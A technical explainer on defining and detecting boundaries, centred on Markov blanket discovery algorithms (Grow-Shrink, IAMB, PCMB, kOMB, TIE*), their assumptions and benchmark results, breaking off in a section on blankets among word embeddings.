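# Detecting and learning boundaries in physical systems, datasets and trained models

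## What a boundary is, and what counts as finding one

A boundary is whatever separates a thing, or a person's domain, from the rest of the world. A membrane separates a cell from the fluid around it, a robot's outer surface separates it from the room, and a diary has limits on who may read it. Usually a person specifies these boundaries for a machine. For example, an engineer enters the length of a robot's arm, or an administrator lists who may open which files. Other methods infer boundaries from data, such as a table of measurements, a video, a robot's record of its own movements, or people's answers about what bothers them.

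Several fields want methods for finding boundaries. A geneticist with readings for 10,000 genes wants to find the few that bear directly on a disease. In AI safety, Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists eight open problems that he thinks a better account of boundaries would help with, including confining an AI system and limiting its side effects. A later post, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, raises the practical difficulty that an AI system would have to detect the boundaries it is meant to respect. It tentatively suggests using causal discovery, the inference of cause and effect from data.

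### Three kinds of boundary

A phone lying on a café table has a physical, a statistical and a normative boundary, and the three do not coincide. The physical boundary is the case, which determines which matter, or which pixels in a photograph, belong to the phone. The statistical boundary is a set of variables through which the inside and outside affect each other, such as touches on the screen, radio signals, current at the charging port and heat. The normative boundary is a rule about what others may enter, use or know. A stranger may look at the phone but may not pick it up, and may not read its messages even when copies are stored on a server in another country.

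The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) contrasts natural boundaries, which rest on some physical discontinuity, with artificial ones, such as the line between Maryland and Pennsylvania, which reflect how people think and organise themselves. The philosopher Barry Smith calls the two kinds "bona fide" and "fiat" boundaries, and his *Drawing Boundaries* (2019) describes fiat boundaries as the product of human demarcation.

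The distinction between natural and artificial does not cleanly separate physical and statistical boundaries from normative ones. An apple's smooth skin is partly an idealisation, because up close its surface is a swarm of particles. A statistical boundary depends on which variables somebody chose to measure, so adding a column to the table can change it. Still, once the table is fixed, we can calculate which variables shield which others, whereas no calculation can settle whether a stranger may read the messages.

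### Conditional independence and causal graphs

Two variables are independent when learning one does not change the odds of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when this holds among cases that share the same value of Z:

$$P(X, Y \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)$$

*Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of yellow fingers and lung cancer, which occur together in old patient records because smoking causes both. Among people with the same smoking habits, yellow fingers give no further information about lung cancer. A conditional independence test is a statistical procedure for deciding, from a finite sample, whether two variables still carry information about each other once others are known.

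Mutual information puts a size on the dependence. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals, on average, about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If X and Y are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. Conditional mutual information, written I(X;Y | Z), is the same calculation done within each value of Z and averaged over those values. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, so it can measure both whether a boundary leaks and how much.

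A causal graph records where dependences come from. Each variable is a node, an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y directly, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. X is then a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. The probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor per variable, each factor depending only on that variable's parents, Pa(X):

$$P(\text{all variables}) = \prod_X P(X \mid Pa(X))$$

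Conditional independence in a causal graph depends mainly on three small layouts. In a chain, X → Z → Y, or a fork, X ← Z → Y, X and Y are dependent until Z is known, and then they become independent. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent until Z is known, and then they become dependent. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) stress in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that chains in either direction and forks produce the same independences in observational data, so no set of independence tests can tell them apart, whereas a collider produces a pattern that none of the others can.

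### The Markov blanket

A Markov blanket of a variable T is a set of variables that, once known, makes T independent of all the other variables in the data. The set of all variables except T always qualifies, so the useful object is the minimal Markov blanket, from which no variable can be removed without losing that independence. The minimal blanket is often called the Markov boundary, but usage varies. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) defines the two terms separately, then uses "blanket" for both. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes minimality in its definition of a blanket.

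In a causal graph the minimal blanket of a variable ordinarily consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. A five-variable graph shows why:

D → A → T → C ← S

T is the target. A is its direct cause, D a cause further back, C an effect of T, and S a separate cause of C. The product rule gives

$$P(D,A,T,C,S) = P(D)\,P(A \mid D)\,P(T \mid A)\,P(S)\,P(C \mid T,S)$$

Now suppose that all the variables except T are known, and ask for the odds of T. Dividing the product by its sum over the possible values t of T cancels every factor that does not mention T:

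$$P(T \mid D,A,C,S) = \frac{P(T \mid A)\,P(C \mid T,S)}{\sum_t P(t \mid A)\,P(C \mid t,S)}$$

D cancels, leaving only A, C and S, so those three form a blanket. The same cancellation works in any causal graph. T appears in its own factor, which also contains its parents, and in each child's factor, which also contains the child and the child's other parents. All other variables cancel.

No arrow links S to T, and S alone carries no information about T. It belongs in T's blanket because of C. Suppose that A has a value that leaves T a fair coin, that S is another fair coin, and that C is 1 if T or S (or both) is 1 and 0 otherwise. When C is 1, three equally likely combinations of T and S remain, and T is 1 in two of them, so the probability that T is 1 rises from one half to two thirds. Learning that S is 0 then makes T certain to be 1, because something must have produced C. Learning that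 S is 1 instead returns the probability to one half, because S already explains C. With A fixed, conditioning on C raises the mutual information between T and S from 0 bits to about 0.19. The lung-cancer graph in Yu, Guo and colleagues' survey has the same structure. An allergy is independent of lung cancer, but in a patient who coughs it is another possible explanation, so it belongs in the blanket of lung cancer.

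The cancellation proves that A, C and S are enough to form a blanket. Proving that none of them can be dropped, and that the minimal blanket is unique, requires a further assumption called faithfulness. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, not a numerical coincidence such as two causal routes whose effects exactly offset each other.

A detector can correctly find that A is in T's blanket without learning whether A causes T or T causes A. If the first two arrows are reversed, so that T causes A and A causes D, every independence in the example stays the same and the minimal blanket is still A, C and S. Telling the two cases apart may take an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and watching what changes.

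Direction matters when a boundary encloses a system rather than a single variable. Many accounts divide such a system and its surroundings into internal variables, sensory variables (inputs), active variables (outputs) and external variables. Critch adds time to this division and calls a living thing's boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He measures inward leakage as the conditional mutual information between the environment's present state and the system's next internal and active states, given the system's own present state, including its sensory inputs. Outward leakage is defined symmetrically. Both are zero for a perfect boundary, and he expects real organisms to come close at best.

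### Scoring a detector

Every method that claims to find boundaries needs something to compare its answer with, and four kinds of comparison are in use.

A researcher can start from a known graph, generate artificial data from it, hide the graph from the algorithm and check the blankets that come back. Three numbers summarise the result. Precision is the share of the returned variables that truly belong to the blanket, recall is the share of the true members that the algorithm returned, and F1 combines them:

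$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a detector returns A, C and D as the blanket of T in the five-variable graph. Two of these are correct and the true blanket has three members, so precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. A detector that returns all four other variables scores higher, with a precision of three quarters, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. In a network of 801 variables, the largest that Yu, Guo and colleagues used, returning every other variable would give a precision of about one in eighty for a target whose blanket has ten members, so a score means little without the size of the graph.

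Finding blankets is hard even on familiar test networks. Lee and colleagues tested their own algorithm and several older ones on finding the blankets of the ten variables with the most neighbours, using 5,000 samples from each of four standard networks. The best F1 on each network ranged from 0.52 to 0.82. These conditions were also favourable, because data generated from a complete network contain no hidden variables (unmeasured variables that affect the data), while real data nearly always do.

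A simulation with known parts provides a ground truth for physical boundaries, as the known graph does for statistical ones. A programmer builds a world of bodies, cells or particles, records which elements belong to which body, and measures how far the detector's grouping overlaps with that record. This works well when the programmer deliberately defined the parts. When a pattern instead emerges from simple rules and holds together for a while, the program doesn't specify where it ends, so the detector's grouping can only be compared with an observer's description of the pattern.

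Human labels are the usual standard for photographs and video. People outline the objects, and the researcher compares the detector's outlines with theirs. The vagueness of ordinary things complicates this comparison. The encyclopedia's example is Mount Everest, whose margins nobody can trace exactly. On one view it discusses, there are many parcels of land, each with a precise edge, and speakers have never settled which one is Everest, so a detector that picks a different parcel from the labeller's has not obviously made a mistake.

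For real measurements with no known graph, researchers instead judge a blanket by how well it predicts the target. This is sound in principle, because a blanket that shields the target from everything else holds all the information the data contain about the target. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) therefore treats the blanket as the theoretically optimal set of inputs for a classifier. Yu, Guo and colleagues scored blankets this way on eight real data sets, feeding the selected variables to three standard classifiers and comparing their performance.

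However, a classifier can do well on a set of variables that is not the Markov blanket. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer fairly well in old records, and testing on more old records would not expose the error. The error would show up once smokers began to keep their fingers clean, a change that Yu, Guo and colleagues imagine.

None of this transfers easily to normative boundaries. Predicting behaviour well is no evidence of having found one, because what people do can differ from what they are allowed to do. A model could predict perfectly which commuters will read their neighbour's screen without containing any information about whether the neighbour minds. Simulated people have whatever norms the programmer gave them, so matching the simulation only shows agreement with the programmer. Laws, property registers and consent forms are written records of human judgments. A proposed normative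 boundary can therefore only be scored against rules people state or labels collected from them.

Critch disagrees with part of this. He argues that the preservation of boundaries has a relatively objective meaning, since causation and mutual information do not depend on anyone's tastes. He also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, open their membranes to exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries without violating them, because the exchange follows both organisms' decision rules. He also conjectures that living systems tend to develop norms of respecting one another's boundaries, though he labels this as speculation.

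The proposal gives a detector something measurable to look for, which is whether a crossing went through the other party's own decision-making. At least for people, this seems to fall short of permission. Someone who hands over a wallet at knifepoint also acts on a decision rule, and nearly everyone would call that a violation. To tell the robbery from a gift, people have to judge which decisions count as free, because the mutual information doesn't measure that.

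The judgments also change with the setting. A patient tells her doctor things that she would not want her employer to hear. The theory of contextual integrity starts from cases like this, and holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting where the information was shared. A detector's score therefore depends as much on whom the researcher asks as on the detector's output, and 80 percent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree with each other.

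## Algorithms that find the Markov blanket of one variable

Any subset of the other variables could be the minimal Markov blanket of T, and there are usually too many subsets to check them all. For one variable in a table of 37, there are 2^36 subsets, or about 69 billion. For one gene among 10,000, the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Learning the entire causal graph and reading the blanket off it is not much better, because learning the graph is NP-hard, as Yu and colleagues point out. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

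The algorithms in use build the blanket one variable at a time. In the simplest ones, each addition takes roughly one calculation per remaining variable, so finding ten blanket members among 10,000 genes takes roughly 100,000 calculations. This approach only works if the data meet certain conditions and include enough samples for the statistical tests.

### Growing and shrinking

Dimitris Margaritis and Sebastian Thrun published the Grow-Shrink algorithm in 1999. It keeps a set of candidates, which starts empty, and has two phases:

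1. Grow: go through the variables and add any that is dependent on T given the current candidates. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.
2. Shrink: take each candidate in turn and remove it if it is independent of T given the other candidates.

The graph D → A → T → C ← S shows why both phases are necessary. Let D and S be fair coins. A copies D 90 percent of the time, T copies A 90 percent of the time, and C is 1 if T, S or both are 1. Suppose for now that every test gives the right answer and that the algorithm goes through the variables in the order S, D, A, C.

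S alone carries no information about T, so the algorithm leaves it out. D carries 0.32 bits, because it affects A and A affects T, so the algorithm adds it. It then adds A, which carries 0.21 bits given D, and C, which carries 0.14 bits given D and A. Only S remains for the second pass. C is now in the candidate blanket, and given C, S carries about 0.09 bits of information about T, so the algorithm adds S. In the shrink phase, it tests D given A, C and S and finds no dependence, because A already contains all the information D has about T. It removes D and keeps A, C and S, which is the correct blanket.

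The algorithm added D because it reached D before A. In a large table it can add many false members this way, and each one makes later tests less reliable. Margaritis and Thrun reduced the problem by taking the variables in order of their individual association with T, strongest first. In the example, A has 0.53 bits and comes before D, so the algorithm never adds D.

However, this order is a bad one for variables like S. The literature calls the other parents of T's children its "spouses", and spouses typically have little or no association with T until a child is among the candidates. They therefore come last, after any false members have piled up. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*, presented IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket), which recalculates every association after each addition and always adds the strongest remaining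 variable. In the example, the bits that each variable carries about T change as follows:

| Variable | Given nothing | Given A | Given A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | already in | already in |
| D | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.14 | already in |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

IAMB adds A, then C, then S. S has gone from last place to the only variable worth adding.

IAMB still needs its shrink phase, which is identical to Grow-Shrink's. *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries* (Peña, Nilsson and colleagues, 2006) gives an example. A station T sends a number from 0 to 3 to a receiver R through two relays. One relay receives only whether the number is in the upper half, and the other only whether it is odd. The two relays form T's blanket, because R receives information about the number only through them. But if there is little noise, R carries nearly two bits about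 the number and each relay only about one, so IAMB adds R first and has to remove it in the shrink phase.

Tsamardinos and Aliferis compared IAMB and Grow-Shrink on random networks of 50, 200 and 1,000 variables, with 1,000 to 20,000 samples. They scored each algorithm by the area under a curve that plots true members found against false members admitted, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. When the blanket contained one spouse, IAMB averaged 92.3 and Grow-Shrink 86.6. With four spouses, the averages fell to 86.7 and 74.2. This widening gap would be expected if Grow-Shrink's main weakness was its fixed order. Their unpublished runs suggested that the simple ordering may do better with small samples, and they recommended it below about 300 samples.

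### What a conditional independence test costs

The traces above assumed tests that never err. A real test has a limited number of samples and has to decide whether a dependence in them is more than chance. For variables with a few possible values, a common choice is the G² test. It sorts the samples into groups that share the same values of the conditioning variables Z, and within each group compares the observed counts with the counts that independence would produce:

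$$G^2 = 2\sum_{x,y,z} n_{xyz}\,\ln\frac{n_{xyz}\,n_{z}}{n_{xz}\,n_{yz}}$$

Here n with subscripts is the number of samples with those values. G² is about 1.39 times the number of samples times the conditional mutual information in the sample, measured in bits.

Even when the variables are independent, chance makes G² positive, with an average roughly equal to its degrees of freedom. For two-valued variables with k conditioning variables, that number is 2^k. With no conditioning variables, the average is 1 and a test at the 1 percent level declares a dependence when G² exceeds 6.6. With eight, the average is 256 and the threshold is about 312. A real dependence then has to raise G² about 56 above its chance average instead of about 6, which takes many more samples. The test's power, its probability of detecting a real dependence, therefore falls as the conditioning set grows.

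The algorithms skip tests when there are too few samples for a reliable result. Peña and colleagues require five samples per degree of freedom. If all the variables are binary, a test needs 40 samples with three conditioning variables, 5,120 with ten, and over five million with twenty.

This rule severely limits IAMB because IAMB always conditions on its entire candidate set. To add the last member of a blanket, it must condition on all the others. In Pigs, a standard test network where every variable has three possible values, one variable has a blanket of 68 members. Adding the last member would take about 2 × 10^33 samples.

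Continuous measurements are cheaper to test if they follow a joint normal distribution. Fisher's Z test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between X and Y after subtracting the linear effect of Z. Its test statistic is

$$\sqrt{n-|Z|-3}\;\cdot\;\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\hat\rho}{1-\hat\rho}\right|$$

where ρ̂ is the partial correlation in the sample, n the number of samples and |Z| the number of conditioning variables. Each extra conditioning variable costs one sample, which matters for a gene study with 100 patients but hardly at all for a survey of 10,000 people. The catch is that a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions. A U-shaped relationship can have no correlation at all, and the test would miss it.

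No conditional independence test can work without assumptions. Averin and colleagues describe a 2020 proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that a test that limits false alarms for every continuous distribution has no power to detect any dependence. Every blanket an algorithm returns therefore depends partly on assumptions about the shape of the relationships between variables.

### Finding parents and children first

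Conditioning on the whole candidate set is often unnecessary. Under faithfulness, a parent or child of T stays dependent on T whatever other variables one conditions on. So if even one small set makes X and T independent, X is neither a parent nor a child of T. In the example, conditioning on A alone rules out D.

MMMB and HITON-MB, both from 2003, use this fact to search first for T's parents and children and then for its spouses. MMMB builds its list of parents and children one variable at a time. For each remaining variable, it calculates the weakest association with T given any subset of the current list, then adds the variable for which this value is highest. HITON-MB adds variables in order of their simple association with T and prunes the list after every addition.

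To find T's spouses, the algorithms look at the parents and children of T's parents and children. In the example, T's parents and children are A and C. A's neighbours include D, and C's include S, so D and S are the possible spouses. The algorithm has already found a set that separates each of them from T. For S that set is empty, and adding C to it makes S and T dependent, so S is a spouse. For D the set is {A}, which already contains the only neighbour linking D to T, so D is not a spouse.

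Peña and colleagues found that both published algorithms could return wrong answers even with perfect tests and faithful data. One problem is that a descendant of T can wrongly stay in the list of T's children. Suppose that T affects Q, Q affects S, and another variable R affects both Q and S. S is not T's child, but separating it from T requires conditioning on Q and R together. R is independent of T, so it never enters T's list, and S is never removed. Running the same search from S fixes this. Q and R both enter S's list and together separate S from T, so T is excluded from S's list and the algorithm can drop S from T's.

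The spouse search also had an error. In a graph where P affects Q and R, Q affects T, and both T and R affect S, MMMB can wrongly add P to the Markov blanket of T. MMMB checks every possible spouse against every child, so it can test P against S. Conditioning on S makes T and R dependent, and P is a cause of R, so P can look like a spouse of T. HITON-MB can make the opposite error on the same graph and drop R, which is a true spouse.

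Peña and colleagues' algorithm, PCMB (parents and children based Markov boundary), includes the check from both sides and tests a possible spouse only against the neighbour that led to it. They proved it correct under faithfulness. The number of samples it needs depends on the graph's structure, not on the size of the blanket. If the graph is a tree, PCMB never has to condition on more than one variable, even for a blanket of 68.

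The algorithm needs fewer samples but more tests. A list of ten candidates has 1,024 subsets, and the algorithm may have to try many of them for each variable. PCMB also repeats the search for each of T's neighbours, and for their neighbours, to do its check from both sides.

### Assumptions about the data

Adding variables one at a time fails when variables matter only in combination. Suppose that X and Y are independent fair coins and that T is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither X nor Y alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it. The unique blanket of T is {X, Y}, but Grow-Shrink adds neither variable and returns an empty set. Tsamardinos and Aliferis used this case to correct the 1999 paper's claim that the algorithm works whenever the blanket is unique.

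The coins violate what is known as the composition property:

$$T \perp X \mid Z \;\text{ and }\; T \perp Y \mid Z \;\Rightarrow\; T \perp \{X, Y\} \mid Z$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, if neither of two things carries information about T on its own, the pair doesn't either. Faithfulness implies composition, but composition can hold without faithfulness.

Peña and colleagues proved that IAMB needs only the composition property to find a minimal Markov blanket of T, as long as the tests are correct. When the grow phase stops, each variable outside the candidate set is independent of T given the candidates. By composition, the outside variables are then jointly independent of T given the candidates, so the candidates form a blanket. Removing a candidate that is independent of T given the other candidates leaves a blanket, and when no such candidate remains, the blanket is minimal.

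This relaxation is useful because composition holds for every joint normal distribution, and also when the measured variables are part of a larger faithful system with some variables hidden. With hidden variables, IAMB still returns a minimal blanket among the measured variables, though its members need not be parents, children or spouses of T. Composition doesn't guarantee a unique minimal blanket. If T, X and Y are always equal, then {X} and {Y} are both minimal blankets, and IAMB returns one of them.

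MMMB, HITON-MB and PCMB need full faithfulness because they infer the target's parents and children from the independences. If that inference is wrong, the set they return may not be a Markov blanket.

### Benchmark results

Peña and colleagues compared IAMB with PCMB on data sampled from two known networks. They drew ten data sets at each sample size and used every variable as a target. On Alarm, a medical network with 37 variables, the two algorithms found similar shares of the true blanket members, fewer than half with 100 samples and 92 percent with 20,000. At 20,000 samples, PCMB returned no false members, while about 6 percent of the members IAMB returned were false. On Pigs, which has 441 variables, PCMB found essentially every member with 500 samples, and IAMB found 84 percent. For the variable with 68 blanket members, PCMB recovered the whole blanket from the same samples and IAMB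 recovered 4 percent of it.

Yu and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with five data sets per network at each of two sample sizes. At 5,000 samples and a 1 percent test threshold, the average F1 over all variables in each network was as follows:

| Algorithm | Child (20 variables) | Alarm (37) | Pigs (441) | Gene (801) | Seconds per target on Pigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
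| IAMB | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| MMMB | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 6.47 |
| HITON-MB | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 9.74 |
| PCMB | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 29.15 |

Grow-Shrink's collapse is probably not entirely due to the 1999 algorithm, because Yu and colleagues describe a version that picks dependent variables at random instead of by association. The high scores at the bottom of the table are averages over all variables, most of which have small blankets, so failing on a few highly connected variables barely lowers them.

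IAMB's F1 on Pigs fell from 0.80 with 500 samples to 0.71 with 5,000 because its precision fell from 98 to 62 percent. This is probably because more tests pass the reliability rule when the sample is larger, and each additional test can admit a false member. At a 1 percent threshold, one pass over 440 unrelated variables should produce about four false alarms. PCMB is less prone to this error because it usually admits a false member only if false alarms occur in both directions, from the target and from the other variable.

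This strictness can hurt accuracy on real data. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the arcene data set, which has 10,000 features and only 100 samples, a naive Bayes classifier reached 80 percent accuracy with the variables MMMB chose, 69 percent with IAMB's and 61 percent with PCMB's. On dorothea, with 100,000 features and 800 samples, PCMB selected an average of 0.6 variables, so many runs must have returned none. IAMB scored 93 percent there, but 90 percent of the samples belong to one class, so always guessing that class would do almost as well. Yu and colleagues also found that parents and children alone predicted as well as the full blanket. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has found the spouses, and without them the selected variables do not make the target independent of the rest.

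Peña and colleagues' largest test was to predict which drug compounds bind to thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, from 139,351 yes-or-no features describing each compound's three-dimensional shape. The training set had 1,909 compounds, 42 of which bound, and the test set had 634. Chemists had designed the test compounds after seeing the earlier results, so the training and test sets differed systematically. The score averaged the accuracy on binding and non-binding compounds, so guessing would score 50 percent.

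IAMB chose six features and scored 54 percent, taking about 40 minutes per run on a 2.4 GHz Pentium. PCMB usually chose about three features and scored 63 percent in about two hours. The winner of a 2001 competition on the same data had scored 68 percent with four features. So both algorithms could process a table of this size, but neither found the best available set of features.

Peña and colleagues then tried KIAMB, a version of IAMB that considers only a random share of the eligible variables at each step. In 114 runs it returned 85 different sets. Twelve runs scored 69 percent, and 17 scored below 53 percent, IAMB's worst score. They acknowledge that picking the best run by its test score would overstate the method's performance, but argue that the risk is no greater than in the competition, which also had 114 entries.

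A randomised version of PCMB did worse, and its worst run selected three features and scored 26 percent. Those three were not a Markov blanket, because the target T still depended on other variables given them. Adding the missing variables one by one produced a six-feature set that scored 69 percent. Peña and colleagues blame the strategy of splitting the problem into parts, which only works if the data are faithful, and these data apparently were not.

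### Current uses and tests

Besides choosing inputs for classifiers, blanket discovery is also a step in learning whole causal graphs. The 2026 survey by Averin and colleagues describes running Grow-Shrink on every variable and joining the results into a draft of the graph. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of variables. The standard alternative, the PC algorithm, starts with every pair connected and deletes links. In the worst case, its number of tests grows exponentially with the number of links per variable. Averin and colleagues focus mainly on biomedical uses, such as finding which genes or proteins regulate one another. Li and colleagues' 2026 framework for causal structure learning also uses blankets.

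The conditional independence tests in everyday use are mostly old. Averin and colleagues examined seven software libraries in February 2026 and found that all of them included Fisher's Z, along with G² or the closely related chi-squared test. Fisher's Z is the default for continuous data in most pipelines. People with mixed data often bin continuous variables so that they can use G², but this changes the hypothesis being tested, because two variables can be independent given a patient's exact age and still be dependent given only her age bracket.

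Newer tests make weaker assumptions about the shape of the relationships. Kernel tests check whether samples that are similar in X are also similar in Y after removing the influence of Z, and can detect many nonlinear dependences. The generalised covariance measure trains one model to predict X from Z and another to predict Y from Z, then checks whether their errors are correlated. Either model can use any machine-learning method. Work from 2025 includes tests built on diffusion models and methods that combine several tests into one. None of the seven libraries has a built-in test based on machine learning, and only two have kernel tests.

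The flexible tests are also slow. The running time of the standard kernel test grows with the cube of the number of samples, so each test takes about eight times as long when the number of samples doubles. At one second per test, a single pass over the 139,351 thrombin features would take about 39 hours, and IAMB needs a new pass for every variable it adds.

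## When the data give the wrong blanket, or several

Faster tests would not fix every wrong blanket, because in some data the dependences appear only in combinations of variables, which a search that tests one variable at a time never checks. In other data, several different blankets are equally correct.

### Parity

Testing variables in pairs solves the previous section's example, in which two coins determine T only together. Lee and colleagues describe a case where testing pairs also fails. Let X1, X2 and X3 be fair coins, and let Y equal their sum modulo 2 (1 if an odd number of coins show 1, otherwise 0) 90 percent of the time. Knowing one or two of the coins gives no information about Y, because the remaining coins still make odd and even sums equally likely. Yet once two coins are known, the third carries 0.53 bits about Y. Grow-Shrink tests each coin alone, so it finds no dependence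 and returns an empty blanket.

They propose a weaker version of faithfulness, called k-order faithfulness. It requires only that, for each blanket member X, conditioning on some set Z of at most k other variables exposes X's dependence on the target Y, and that adding other blanket candidates to Z does not remove the dependence. A spouse needs k = 1, because it depends on the target only when the child is known, and the three coins need k = 2.

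The algorithm built on this assumption, kOMB (k-order Markov blanket), is a modified Grow-Shrink. For each variable outside the candidate set, it conditions on every set of up to k other variables. When a set reveals a dependence on the target that no small group of current candidates accounts for, kOMB adds the variable and the set together. On the three coins, it tests one coin given the other two, finds the 0.53 bits and adds all three at once.

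Lee and colleagues tried this on several noisy functions of three coins, drawing ten data sets of 100 samples for each and using all four variables as targets. Of the eight older algorithms they considered, Grow-Shrink did best on these problems. The average F1 scores were:

| Y usually equals 1 when | Grow-Shrink | kOMB, k = 1 | kOMB, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an odd number of coins show 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
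| exactly one coin shows 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| at least one coin shows 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| all three coins show 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Only the first function violates faithfulness. In the second, each coin alone affects Y, which is 1 in 50 percent of cases when X1 is 0 and 30 percent when X1 is 1. But X1 alone gives only 0.03 bits of information about Y. With 100 samples, G² averages about 5, below the threshold of 6.6, and the test misses the dependence about 70 percent of the time. Given the other two coins, X1 gives 0.40 bits, and G² averages about 59, above the threshold of 13. As a result, Grow-Shrink recovered 28 percent of the blanket members from 100 samples, while kOMB with k = 2 recovered all of them. With 1,000 samples, both methods recovered all the members.

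Testing larger combinations can lower accuracy and takes much longer. On the Barley network, whose variables have many possible values, raising k from 1 to 2 cut kOMB's F1 from 0.52 to 0.31, because the larger conditioning sets left the tests with little power. The running time was 336 seconds, against one or two for the older algorithms. On Alarm, k = 2 scored 0.82 and the best older algorithm 0.77, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. The method also can't scale to gene data as it stands. Ten thousand genes form about 170 billion triples, and at a 1 percent threshold more than a billion of them would pass the test by chance. Even k = 2 would fail on a four-coin version of the three-coin example that k = 1 gets wrong.

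### Copies

Suppose a valve's position X controls the pressure T in a pipe, and a display Y always shows that position. Once either X or Y is known, the other adds no information about T. Both {X} and {Y} are therefore minimal blankets of T, and no amount of data will give a reason to choose one over the other.

This case violates the intersection property:

$$T \perp X \mid \{Y\} \cup Z \;\text{ and }\; T \perp Y \mid \{X\} \cup Z \;\Rightarrow\; T \perp \{X, Y\} \mid Z$$

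Under the intersection property, if each of two sets of variables is redundant given the other, then both are redundant together. When the property holds, the minimal blanket is unique. Suppose T had two different minimal blankets. Each would make the other's extra members redundant, so by the intersection property both sets of extra members would be redundant given the members the blankets share. The shared members would then form a blanket, so neither of the original two would be minimal.

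*On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys conditions that guarantee the property. The best known is that every combination of values has a positive probability, so that the valve can be open while the display reads closed, however rarely. A weaker condition is also enough, and it can be checked with a drawing that lists the values of X in one column and the values of Y in another, with a link between any two that can occur together. If the links join all the values into one piece, the property holds for X and Y whatever T is. (With other variables Z in the condition, each value of Z needs its own drawing.) If Y is an exact copy of X, each value is linked only to its twin, so the drawing splits into separate pieces. It also splits for two thermometers that disagree about degrees but always agree on whether the temperature is above freezing.

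Errors in real copies can make the minimal blanket unique, but not necessarily the right one. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, proved that any of the minimal blankets can become the only one if a tiny random share of the readings outside it is replaced with noise. For example, if the display is perfect and the log of the valve's position has one error in 2,000 readings, the pressure's only minimal blanket contains the display and excludes the position, although the valve is the cause. At that error rate, the two columns are still identical in about 60 percent of 1,000-row tables, and the algorithm's choice between them is then arbitrary.

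From this Wang and Wang derive an impossibility theorem about measuring the strength of X's effect on T. They require the measure to depend only on the joint distribution of the data, to change smoothly with that distribution, to be zero when X is outside a unique minimal blanket, and to be at least as large as the conditional mutual information when X is inside it. If X belongs to some minimal blankets of T but not all, no measure satisfies all four requirements. One tiny change to the data puts X in the unique blanket and another puts it outside, so a smooth measure would need two different values at the same point.

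One practical remedy is to check whether the blanket is unique before trusting it. Wang and Wang's test finds one blanket, then searches the table again with each member of that blanket left out in turn. If a new set shields the target T from the old one, there are several minimal blankets. In one simulation, T had the blanket {X1, X2, X3} and X4 was a copy of X2. With X2 left out, a correct search returns {X1, X3, X4}, which contains the same information.

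Testing each variable given all the others would be more direct, since a variable that still depends on the target belongs to every minimal blanket. But with ten two-valued variables, this means conditioning on nine at once, which requires 2,560 samples under the five-sample rule from the previous section. In the simulations, this version too often reported several blankets because it had missed a dependence. The deletion test worked well with KIAMB as its search method as long as composition held. When the target depended on the sum of two coins modulo 2, a search that starts from all the variables and removes the least informative did much better than KIAMB.

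Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, introduced TIE*, a family of algorithms that finds every minimal blanket. They compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from different fields. According to Wang and Wang, their own test amounts to running TIE* until it finds a second blanket. The number of minimal blankets can be large. If a blanket has ten members and each has one exact copy, there are 2^10, or 1,024, versions of it.

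Gene expression was an early application. Several sets of genes predict breast cancer survival almost equally well, and a biologist learns more from a list of all of them than from an arbitrary pick. The thesis *Algorithms for discovery of multiple Markov boundaries* reports that TIE* recovered exactly the true gene signatures in simulated data. On real expression data, the signatures it found predicted better and were more reproducible than those of earlier algorithms.

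### Blankets among a model's word vectors

The same problem appears inside trained models. Many language and image models represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that defines a vector. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, looked for blankets among such vectors, so that "eggplant", for instance, might be shielded from other words by "vegetable" and "purple". They replaced conditional independence with partial orthogonality. Two vectors a and b are partially orthogonal given a set C if what remains of a and what remains of b are at right angles after removing everything that lies in the span of C:

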